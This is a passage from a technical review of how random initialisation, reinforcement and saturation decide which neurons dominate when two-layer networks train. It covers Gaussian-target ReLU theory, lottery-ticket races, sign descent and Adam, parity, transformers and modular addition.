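the neuron's growing mode. All growing modes increase by the same factor per step. The part of the hidden weights at right angles to θ hardly changes, so the growing part soon dwarfs it and the neuron turns towards θ or −θ. Define a neuron's size as the length of its hidden weights times the length of its output weights. Each neuron's share of the total size among neurons with the same output sign is then proportional to the square of its initial growing mode.

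Suppose three neurons start with hidden and output weights of equal length, and their cosines with the directions they will learn are 0.5, 0 and −0.5. Their growing modes are in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1, so their final sizes are in the ratio 9 : 4 : 1. All three end up pointing the same way. Random starting directions matter much less in high dimension because the cosines are close to zero. Two neurons with cosines of 0.01 and −0.01, typical in 10,000 dimensions, end up within about 4% of each other in size. Any larger differences would have to come from unequal starting lengths.

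As the network approaches the target, the remaining error shrinks, so the push on every neuron weakens. Neurons with the same output sign slow down together, so their shares stay fixed. Tsikouras and colleagues prove that, for small enough starting weights, every neuron is close to θ or −θ before the network fits the target and stays close until it does. They also prove that the shares match the prediction up to a small relative error.

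The network can fit the target perfectly without its neurons aligning with θ. A pair of neurons pointing in opposite directions, with opposite output weights, computes a linear function exactly, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. Two such pairs can point away from θ and still add up to the target. With four or more neurons there are infinitely many such solutions, and SGD would stay at any of them because the gradient there is zero. Small starting weights lead it to the aligned solutions instead. Earlier work in 2026 by Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi covered only networks with two neurons, where a perfect fit determines the neurons' directions.

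To test the prediction, Tsikouras and colleagues trained 20 networks at each of three widths on 2,000 fixed examples with 20 input dimensions. All neurons started at the same size, with cosines between −0.5 and 0.5. The table compares the logarithms of each neuron's observed and predicted shares.

| Neurons | Runs that fitted the target | Correlation | Median absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 of 20 | 0.967 | 0.038 |
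| 16 | 20 of 20 | 0.949 | 0.085 |
| 64 | 20 of 20 | 0.956 | 0.086 |

The correlation is at least 0.948 at every width. An error of 0.086 means a typical share is within about 9% of its prediction. Predicting equal shares for all neurons gives errors of roughly 0.18 to 0.30. With 16 neurons, a learning rate ten times smaller, and 32,000 examples, the correlation rises to 0.996.

The result depends strongly on the starting scale. In one set of runs, all networks fitted the target when the scale parameter was 0.03 or less, and none did within 30,000 steps when it was 0.1 or more. With Xavier initialisation, a common default for starting weights, no run fitted the target within 15,000 steps, and the neurons did not align.

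Other departures from the theorem's assumptions mattered less. The prediction held for symmetric inputs that were not Gaussian, and for a curved target that the network could not fit exactly. Moderate noise in the training targets hardly changed the shares, although very long training turned the neurons away from θ. Unequal input variances made training harder. When the target lay along the direction with the smallest variance, and the largest variance was ten times greater, no run succeeded in 40,000 steps. With a smaller learning rate and 400,000 steps, 14 of 20 runs succeeded.

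### A race between neurons on image data

Pinson (2026), in *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race*, reaches a conclusion that seems to contradict this one. Pinson also trains both layers of a ReLU network from random weights, but for classification, with a softmax and the cross-entropy loss. The early push on a neuron points towards the sum of the active examples of one class minus the sum of the active examples of the other. Pinson calls this the neuron's target direction. The output weights soon settle on raising the score of one class and lowering the other's. The neuron's size then grows at a relative rate proportional to

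‖γ‖ · cos δ,

where ‖γ‖ is the strength of the push and δ is the angle between the hidden weights and the target direction.

A neuron mostly turns when it is at right angles to its target direction and mostly grows when it is close to that direction. If two neurons share a target direction and their cosines with it stay at 0.9 and 0.6, the second grows only a hundredfold in the time the first grows a thousandfold.

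As with the polynomial ReLU, the leading neurons reduce the errors that drive the whole group's growth, so the others never catch up. Pinson offers this as an explanation of the lottery ticket conjecture, which holds that gradient descent picks out the winning tickets. Magnitude pruning would remove the neurons that stay small.

Pinson's experiments used greyscale CIFAR-10 images, with aeroplanes and cats in one class and cars and birds in the other. The network had 250 hidden neurons. In the main run, it started from very small weights and trained on 200 images, and the loss stayed flat for a long time before it fell. At step 500, shortly before the loss fell, neurons with a higher cosine were larger, and the relationship was clearly exponential. After training, Pinson merged neurons whose weights had a cosine of at least 0.999 with one another, which left 150 neurons and raised the loss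 by only 0.1%.

Pinson plots each neuron's angle early in training against its final size, and reports that the angles at the random start already predict the final sizes "to a large degree", while those at step 500 predict very well which neurons become the largest. Tsikouras and colleagues use a stricter test, predicting a number for every neuron before training and measuring the error.

The race between neurons was less clear under more ordinary conditions. With starting weights of standard deviation 0.01, the flat period disappeared and Pinson could no longer merge neurons without affecting the loss. With 2,000 images, the exponential pattern was weaker still. In both runs, the neurons' early angles still partly predicted their final sizes.

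Pinson gives several reasons why a neuron's starting weights don't fully predict how it will develop. The target direction depends on which examples activate the neuron, and that set changes as the neuron turns. Groups of neurons that respond to different examples also learn at different speeds, so a single early measurement can come before some of them have started to grow. Once the loss falls, the errors change and the target directions can move, which may make a badly aligned neuron well aligned.

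### Why the two accounts differ

Pinson's growth law also holds in the Gaussian model at any given moment. A neuron whose hidden and output weights have equal length grows at a relative rate proportional to the cosine of its angle with θ or −θ. But the neuron also turns, and its disadvantage disappears once it points the right way, so a bad start has a limited total effect. A neuron that starts at right angles to its target direction ends up a quarter of the size of one that starts perfectly aligned, however long the growth lasts. For starting cosines of 0.9 and 0.6, the final size ratio is (1.9/1.6)², or about 1.4, rather than 10.

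The tenfold gap appears only if the angles stay fixed while the neurons grow. Pinson's derivation assumes that the angles change slowly compared with the sizes. But in the equations for neurons with layers of equal length and one shared, constant target direction, turning and growing take about the same time. So the starting angle alone probably can't explain very large differences in size on the image data. Differences in the push are a more likely cause.

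The geometry of the data allows such differences. Gaussian inputs come in pairs x and −x, and it makes no difference which one activates a neuron. This symmetry fails for photographs, because the negative of a photograph is not equally likely and does not have the opposite label. Two neurons that respond to different subsets of images can therefore have different target directions and different values of ‖γ‖. Unequal values of ‖γ‖ make the neurons grow at different rates, and turning does not remove this difference. Pinson shows this in a toy problem with four clusters of inputs at different distances from the origin. The neurons split into four groups that learn at different speeds, and the loss falls in four separate drops.

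With both squared error and cross-entropy, the gradient shrinks as the fit improves. This preserves each neuron's share when growth rates are equal and makes the leading neurons' advantage permanent when they differ. Cross-entropy also shrinks the gradient separately for each example, so a group of neurons that responds to images the network still misclassifies can keep growing after another group has stopped.

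Smaller starting weights can therefore have opposite effects. When growth rates are equal, they give every neuron time to turn before the network fits the data, but when growth rates differ, they give the fastest neurons more time to pull ahead. The second effect fits Pinson's finding that the race is clearest with very small starting weights.

### Early alignment and neurons that never move

Both accounts describe a period in which neurons turn while the network's output is still close to zero. Boursier and Flammarion (2025), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, analyse this period for general data sets. They train both layers of a ReLU or leaky ReLU network by gradient flow. Each output weight starts with a magnitude at least as large as the norm of its neuron's hidden weights, so it never changes sign.

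At this stage, the push on a neuron depends only on which training examples activate it. Let D(w) be the average of the active inputs, each weighted by how fast its loss falls as the network's output rises. A neuron turns to increase ⟨w, D(w)⟩ if its output weight is positive and to decrease it if the weight is negative. The neurons end up along a few directions, which Boursier and Flammarion call extremal vectors, with at most one for each set of active examples. Their theorem requires the starting weights to be smaller than a limit that depends on the data but not on the number of neurons.

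Some ReLU neurons stop learning, or never start, because they output zero on every training example and so receive no gradient. A neuron can begin this way or become so when its weights turn away from the examples. This doesn't happen with Gaussian inputs and unlimited data, because half of all inputs activate any neuron, but it can be common with few examples.

Boursier and Flammarion give an example with three data points. One set of values that meets their conditions is a target of 1 at x = −0.9, 0.1 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 0.9, with a second input coordinate fixed at 1 to act as a bias. About 27% of randomly oriented neurons respond to none of the three points. The remaining neurons with positive output weights all turn towards a single direction in which they respond to all three. Together they act as one neuron, so the network can only fit a straight line to the data.

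Here the best line is flat, and the network predicts 0.7 at all three points. Two neurons could fit the points perfectly, one rising to the left and one to the right. But the neurons that could have done this have already turned away, and adding a neuron with a negative output weight would only increase the loss. Boursier and Flammarion prove that training never leaves this solution, however wide the network is. Early alignment simplifies the network, in this case too much for it to fit the data.

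### Training both layers on XOR data

In *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Glasgow (2023) trains both layers on an XOR problem with far more noise than the one in *Random Feature Amplification*. Each input has d coordinates, each randomly 1 or −1, and the label is −x₁x₂, so the other d − 2 coordinates are irrelevant. In 10,000 dimensions, the two useful coordinates account for about 1% of the length of a typical neuron's initial weight vector.

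The early growth is exponential even though the output weights hardly change. Two inputs with the same irrelevant coordinates and opposite values of x₁ and x₂ have the same label. If the irrelevant coordinates determine whether the neuron responds, it responds to both inputs or to neither, and their pushes along the useful directions cancel. A net push remains only when the useful coordinates switch the neuron on or off. The probability of this is proportional to the useful coordinates' share of the neuron's weights, so the push is proportional to the neuron's existing alignment.

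Glasgow's gradient formula gives a growth rate of 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, per unit of time, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. At this rate, a hundredfold increase takes about 12 units. By the end of this phase, each of the four useful directions has been learnt by at least a tenth of the neurons, and the useful component of those neurons' weights is much larger than the rest.

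The feedback between the layers then keeps these neurons dominant, because their larger output weights make their hidden weights grow faster. The useful group with the smallest margin grows fastest, because its examples have the largest loss derivatives. Neurons that have not found a useful direction grow no faster than this group, so their contribution to the output stays small compared with that of every useful group. A fraction of the neurons is therefore enough for the network to learn the task.

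Glasgow proves that the loss approaches zero with a number of examples proportional to d, up to logarithmic factors. Kernel methods, including the NTK, need on the order of d² examples. The proof uses a fresh batch of more than d examples at every step and covers only inputs whose coordinates are all 1 or −1.

Glasgow points out that the proof would not work with a fixed second layer, because useful neurons would then grow linearly, and the others could grow just as fast and eventually contribute a noticeable part of the output. This doesn't mean that such a network would fail. Meng and colleagues prove that a network with a fixed second layer can solve XOR, but their proof requires an input dimension of at least order n², where n is the number of examples. Glasgow's setting has more examples than dimensions.

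## Do other optimisers and other tasks select neurons in the same way?

In the network of Cao and colleagues, a filter becomes dominant in three stages. The random start gives it a small head start, its steeper slope makes it grow faster (reinforcement), and the loss derivative shrinks once it fits the data, which stops the others from catching up (saturation). This assumes plain gradient descent with small steps and a simple classification task. Other optimisers and tasks preserve some of these stages but not others.

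### Steps that ignore the size of the gradient

Most large networks are trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size. Theorists often replace Adam with sign gradient descent, which is simpler and behaves similarly when the averages cover only a few steps. Each step moves every weight up or down by η, depending only on the sign of its gradient.

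Suppose the signal μ is 1 in the first coordinate and 0 elsewhere. A filter's alignment is then its first weight times the sign of its class. Each step raises the alignment by η whatever its size, so a steeper slope no longer makes it grow faster. In the earlier four-filter example with a cubic activation, the runner-up would be almost level with the leader when the leader's alignment reached 1, as happens with a plain ReLU under gradient descent.

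Sign steps can also change whether a network learns signal or noise first. Under gradient descent, the signal has an advantage because it appears in all n examples. Sign descent removes this advantage, since a hundred examples that push a weight the same way move it no further than one does. It also favours noise vectors with many non-zero entries, because they move many weights at once. Suppose a noise patch has length 2 and 100 non-zero entries, none of which any other example uses. One sign step raises a filter's response to this noise by about 16η and its alignment with the signal by only η. With 100 examples and an SNR of 0.5, gradient descent with a cubic activation would have learnt the signal first.

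These figures depend on the signal occupying a single coordinate. If a signal of length 1 were spread evenly over 10,000 coordinates, one step could raise the alignment by 100η. Sign-based results therefore depend on the coordinate system, unlike results for plain gradient descent.

### Parity: only the starting signs matter

In a k-sparse parity problem, each input has d entries, each randomly 1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. Glasgow's XOR problem is the case k = 2, up to the sign of the label. Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, train a two-layer network on this task with sign-based steps. Each neuron raises its inner product with the input to the power k and multiplies the result by a fixed output weight a, which is 1 or −1. Its starting weights are all 1 or −1, so no neuron begins with a larger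 alignment than another.

At every step, weight decay shrinks each weight by a fraction η. The sign step then moves the weight by η in the direction of the push, unless the push is below a threshold. Averaged over all inputs, the push on one of the k relevant weights is k!·a times the product of the other k − 1 relevant weights, and the push on an irrelevant weight is zero.

When k = 2 and a = 1, a neuron whose two relevant weights start at 1 and 1 gets a positive push on each, and both stay at 1 because the sign step restores exactly what weight decay removes. If the weights start at 1 and −1, each push points towards zero, and both shrink. In general, a neuron is good if its output weight equals the product of the starting signs of its relevant weights, which is true of about half of all neurons. With d = 1,000 and η = 0.1, the irrelevant weights of every neuron and all the weights of the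 bad neurons fall to a billionth of their starting size in about 200 steps.

The good neurons don't grow, so selection works by eliminating the others. The random start determines which neurons survive by setting their signs, rather than by giving some a head start. There is no saturation either, because the loss is 1 − y·f(x), whose derivative never shrinks.

The good neurons must still cover all 2^k combinations of signs in roughly equal numbers, so the theorem requires a width of order 5^k. The theorem also requires about d^(k−1) examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, whereas a 2022 result for ordinary stochastic gradient descent required about d^(k+1). In tests with k = 2, 3 and 4, networks of 12, 48 and 128 neurons reached accuracies of 99.7%, 97.8% and 96.9%. The plotted good neurons kept their relevant weights and the bad ones shrank, as predicted. The inputs had at most 20 entries,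 so the tests are better evidence for the predicted behaviour of the neurons than for how the number of examples scales with d.

### A transformer in which luck concerns the noise

*On the Optimization and Generalization of Two-Layer Transformers with Sign Gradient Descent* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analyses a network with an attention layer. Each input has a signal patch and a sparse noise patch. The layer's query and key weights determine how much attention each patch gets, and its value weights determine what information the layer takes from it.

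The value weights all grow at the same speed, so their starting alignments hardly matter. Luck matters through the query and key weights. Each neuron has one set of each, and both sets respond to the noise in a given training example. The sign of the key response sets the direction in which the query response moves, and vice versa. If the two responses start with the same sign, they reinforce each other. If they start at 0.03 and −0.02, both move towards zero, the one that started at −0.02 crosses first, and then both grow as positive numbers.

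In a simulation with 2,000 pairs of a neuron and a training example, 965 pairs started with opposite signs, and only 33 still had them after ten steps. The sign of most of a neuron's responses to the training noise then determines how the neuron aligns with the signal. If most are positive, its query weights align positively with the signal and its key weights negatively.

Li and colleagues call a neuron lucky for an example if its response to that example's noise is positive and so are most of its responses to the noise across examples. They prove that this has probability at least 1/4 minus a term of order 1/√n. Each condition holds about half the time, so both would hold with probability about 1/4 if they were independent. The same neuron can be lucky for one example and unlucky for another. Both conditions concern only noise, so a lucky neuron need not have a good start on the signal.

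The network fits its training data quickly, reaching a training loss of ε in a number of steps that grows like log(1/ε), compared with 1/ε in the theorem of Cao and colleagues. But the test loss stays at a constant level, and the attention layer ends up attending only to noise.

The theorem alone doesn't show that sign steps cause the failure, because it assumes noise patches at least n² times as long as the signal. With a cubic activation, n·SNR³ would then be at most about 1/n⁵, and the convolutional network of Cao and colleagues would memorise noise under plain gradient descent as well. The experiments on MNIST digits with added noise are more informative. Gradient descent generalised better than sign descent at every noise level, and Adam also did worse than gradient descent on noisy data. However, Adam didn't fully match sign descent, because one of the late sign changes did not occur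 with the long averages that people normally use in Adam.

### Small batches restore the signal's advantage

Li and colleagues update the weights using all the training examples at once. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks*, show that smaller batches can reverse the outcome. Their network has polynomial ReLU filters with q of at least 3, and their noise is sparse. Adam reaches zero training error with both large and small batches, but its test error is close to 1/2 with large batches and close to zero with small ones.

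Sign steps show why the signal is learned and the noise is not. Suppose there are 100 examples in batches of 10. The signal is in every batch, so one pass through the data raises a filter's alignment with it by about 10η. Each noise vector is in only one batch, so the weights that memorise it receive one step of η from the data. In the other nine steps, only weight decay acts on those weights. Each sign step has size η however weak the decay is, so the decay erases what the single step added. Adam's running averages retain past gradients for a while, so each pass must contain enough batches for their influence to fade.

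In this analysis, the optimiser selects the signal over the noise but doesn't favour a few filters over the rest. Every filter gains alignment with the signal at about the same rate, despite the polynomial activation.

Strong weight decay could make luck matter again. Near the start, the signal's contribution to the gradient of a filter with alignment a is proportional to a^(q−1), while weight decay contributes λ·a in the opposite direction, where λ is its strength. The sign step follows whichever is larger, so a filter grows only if a^(q−2) exceeds λ, ignoring constants. Tang and colleagues prove that training never leaves its starting point if λ is far above σ₀^(q−2). If λ is close to that level, the comparison above suggests that the best-aligned filters would grow while the rest shrank, but the theorems cover only values well above or well below it.

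AdamW, a variant that applies weight decay separately from the gradient, avoids this problem. In tests on CIFAR-10 with batches of 16, Adam's test error rose sharply when λ exceeded 0.05, while AdamW still worked at 0.5. Both optimisers also performed much worse once the batch size passed a critical value. Tang and colleagues point out that some modern image networks train well with large batches, which their theory doesn't explain.

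### Large learning rates can prevent saturation

*Benign Oscillation of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies training with steps so large that the output keeps jumping past its target. Every example contains a weak signal yv, such as the shape of an object. Most also contain a longer, stronger signal yu, such as a typical background. The remaining patches are noise. A fraction ρ of examples lack the strong signal, and only a network that has learnt v can classify new examples of this kind.

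The network has the same fixed second layer as Cao and colleagues' network, with a squared ReLU (q = 2) and the loss (f(x) − y)²/2. With a small learning rate, the network fits most examples using u. Their errors then vanish, and nothing pushes the filters towards v any more. The network therefore fails to learn the weak signal v, just as it fails to learn the losing feature in multi-view data, but here the strength of the signals decides the outcome rather than the random start.

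With a large learning rate, the error never settles at zero. The experiment of Lu and colleagues uses 8 filters per class, a strong signal of length 2 and a learning rate of 1.2. If one follows only the strong signal, the output y·f(x) alternates between about 0.54 and 1.30, when the target is 1. The shortfall of 0.46 is larger than the overshoot of 0.30 because each update to the strong signal's alignment is proportional to the error times the alignment. The alignment is smaller when the output is too low, so the error must be larger for the two updates to cancel.

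The weak signal receives the same errors, but its alignment barely changes within a cycle. The shortfalls therefore outweigh the overshoots, and its alignment grows by about 0.8% every two steps. At that rate it becomes a hundred times larger in about 1,200 steps.

The theorem covers the full data model but assumes the oscillation instead of proving that it occurs. It requires the output on every example with the strong signal to stay at least a fixed distance from its target at every step. The conditions also cap the learning rate at 2m/(5‖u‖²), which is 0.8 in the experiment, below the rate that Lu and colleagues used. For the strong signal alone, the update rule gives a lasting oscillation only when the learning rate is above m/(2‖u‖²), or 1.0 here. The two assumptions are therefore hard to satisfy together, and the theorem is more useful for explaining the mechanism than for predicting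 when it will occur.

The experiment shows the predicted effect. Average test accuracy over five runs was 99.38% with the large learning rate and 93.75% with a rate of 0.1. Each test set had 32 examples, four of them without the strong signal, so a network that guessed on only those four would average 93.75%. Lu and colleagues also report that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 was clearly more accurate with a learning rate of 0.75 than with 0.01, although many things besides weak signals could explain that.

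With q = 2, the filters that respond to a signal keep their initial ratios to one another, so none of this creates lucky filters.

### Modular addition: a race inside each neuron

The closest parallel to the lucky-neuron race outside image-like data is in modular addition, the task of adding two numbers between 0 and p − 1 and giving the remainder after dividing by p. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a two-layer ReLU network with 512 neurons on this task, with p = 23. Each neuron has one input weight for every possible number and one output weight for every possible answer.

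After training, a neuron's 23 input weights and 23 output weights both follow cosine waves of the same frequency. There are 11 possible frequencies. The neuron's random starting weights contain some of each, and training leaves only one. To explain which one remains, He and colleagues analyse a network with a squared activation and small starting weights, in which the frequencies at first grow without affecting one another.

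A frequency gets a head start from a large magnitude in the starting weights and from well-matched phases. The phase is the position of the peaks along the wave, and in a trained neuron the output phase is twice the input phase. The misalignment is the gap between the output phase and twice the input phase. A frequency grows at a rate proportional to the cosine of this gap, and the gap closes at a rate proportional to its sine. At a gap of 60 degrees the frequency grows half as fast as at zero, and above 90 degrees it shrinks until its phases have turned enough to bring the gap below 90 degrees.

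If all the magnitudes are equal, the frequency with the smallest misalignment wins. Otherwise a large starting magnitude can make up for some misalignment. The output is cubic in the weights because the squared response is multiplied by an output weight. Growth therefore speeds up with size, much as it does for a filter with q = 3, and reinforces the random head start.

However, unlike in a network with a few lucky neurons, every neuron learns some frequency, and all 512 end up at nearly the same size. Luck determines which frequency a neuron learns, not whether it is useful. The network needs this variety because each neuron's output also supports many wrong answers, and these errors mostly cancel when the neurons cover every frequency with evenly spread phases. Even then, when the network adds x and y, the scores have false peaks at 2x and 2y that are half as high as the peak at the correct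 answer.

Saturation matters less here than weight decay. He and colleagues also trained on 75% of the possible pairs, with strong weight decay. The network first fitted its training pairs but failed on new ones, while each neuron still contained several frequencies. Weight decay then removed the weaker frequencies, and the test loss dropped sharply, a delayed improvement known as grokking. The losing filters could stay small under gradient descent on the data of Cao and colleagues, but here the weaker frequencies were large enough to harm performance on new pairs.

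The theory covers a squared activation, while most of the experiments use ReLU. He and colleagues tested the link between the two by swapping the activation after training. The network still answered every question correctly with x² or |x| in place of ReLU, but got only about 4% right with x or x³, no better than guessing. This shows that the trained solution relies on the even part of ReLU, but it is weaker evidence about whether the race runs the same way under ReLU.

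Modular addition is an example of composition in a group, a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements. He and colleagues credit Tian (2024) with extending a similar frequency analysis to Abelian groups, in which the order of the two elements doesn't matter. That work mainly describes which solutions minimise a modified loss and gives only a heuristic account of training. It doesn't establish that random starting weights determine the winner in other groups.

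### Wrong labels and weight decay

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (October 2026) trains a network on 80% of all modular addition pairs, with random answers for a fraction of them. In the first 100 epochs (passes through the training data), the loss falls faster on the wrongly labelled pairs than on the correct ones, so the network starts by memorising errors.

Weight decay then shrinks most neurons almost to zero, while a few grow, with their weights concentrated on few frequencies. The data's push on these neurons comes mainly from correctly labelled pairs and is almost unrelated to the wrong labels. The final network generalises well and does not fit the wrong labels. A likely reason is that correct answers all follow the same rule, so their pushes on a wave-like neuron add up, while random answers push in different directions and largely cancel. The same cancellation keeps ReLU neurons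 from learning patterns that both classes share.

When some training labels are wrong, a few neurons come to dominate, unlike in the clean-label network of He and colleagues. Reinforcement favours neurons that already resemble a single wave, and weight decay removes the others. Saturation can't be holding the other neurons back, because a network that ignores the wrong labels still has a large loss on those examples.

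### Contrastive learning and Mamba

In Wen and Li's (2021) analysis of contrastive learning, lucky neurons guarantee that the network learns every useful feature. The network trains without labels, on inputs that each combine a few features from a large set with dense noise. Wen and Li prove that it learns the features if the two altered copies of each input share the features but not much of the noise. Without such alterations, it learns the noise.

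The random start matters because the labels don't specify which feature each neuron should learn. At first, a neuron's projections on all the features grow at about the same relative rate, so their ranking doesn't change. Once the bias, the response threshold described earlier, is in place, the neuron mostly learns from its lucky feature. The reinforcement comes from this threshold, not from a curved activation.

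The proof therefore requires enough neurons for every feature to have a lucky one. For 1,000 features, we calculated earlier that one neuron-feature pair in 5,000 is lucky. At that rate, a network needs about 35,000 neurons to bring the expected number of features without a lucky neuron down to one. Even this may not be enough when some features are much rarer than others, as Liao and colleagues found.

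In the Mamba analysis of Shandirasegaran and colleagues, half of all neurons are lucky. It covers data in which a majority vote among the relevant features sets the label. The proof puts a lower limit on how fast lucky neurons move towards the feature of their class, and an upper limit on how fast they pick up irrelevant ones. It also shows that unlucky neurons receive only small gradients in all these directions. The lucky neurons therefore supply the margin on new data, and the unlucky ones change too little to cancel it. The head start is again random, but it only has to put a neuron on the right side of zero, and the guarantee doesn't need any lucky neuron to outgrow the others.
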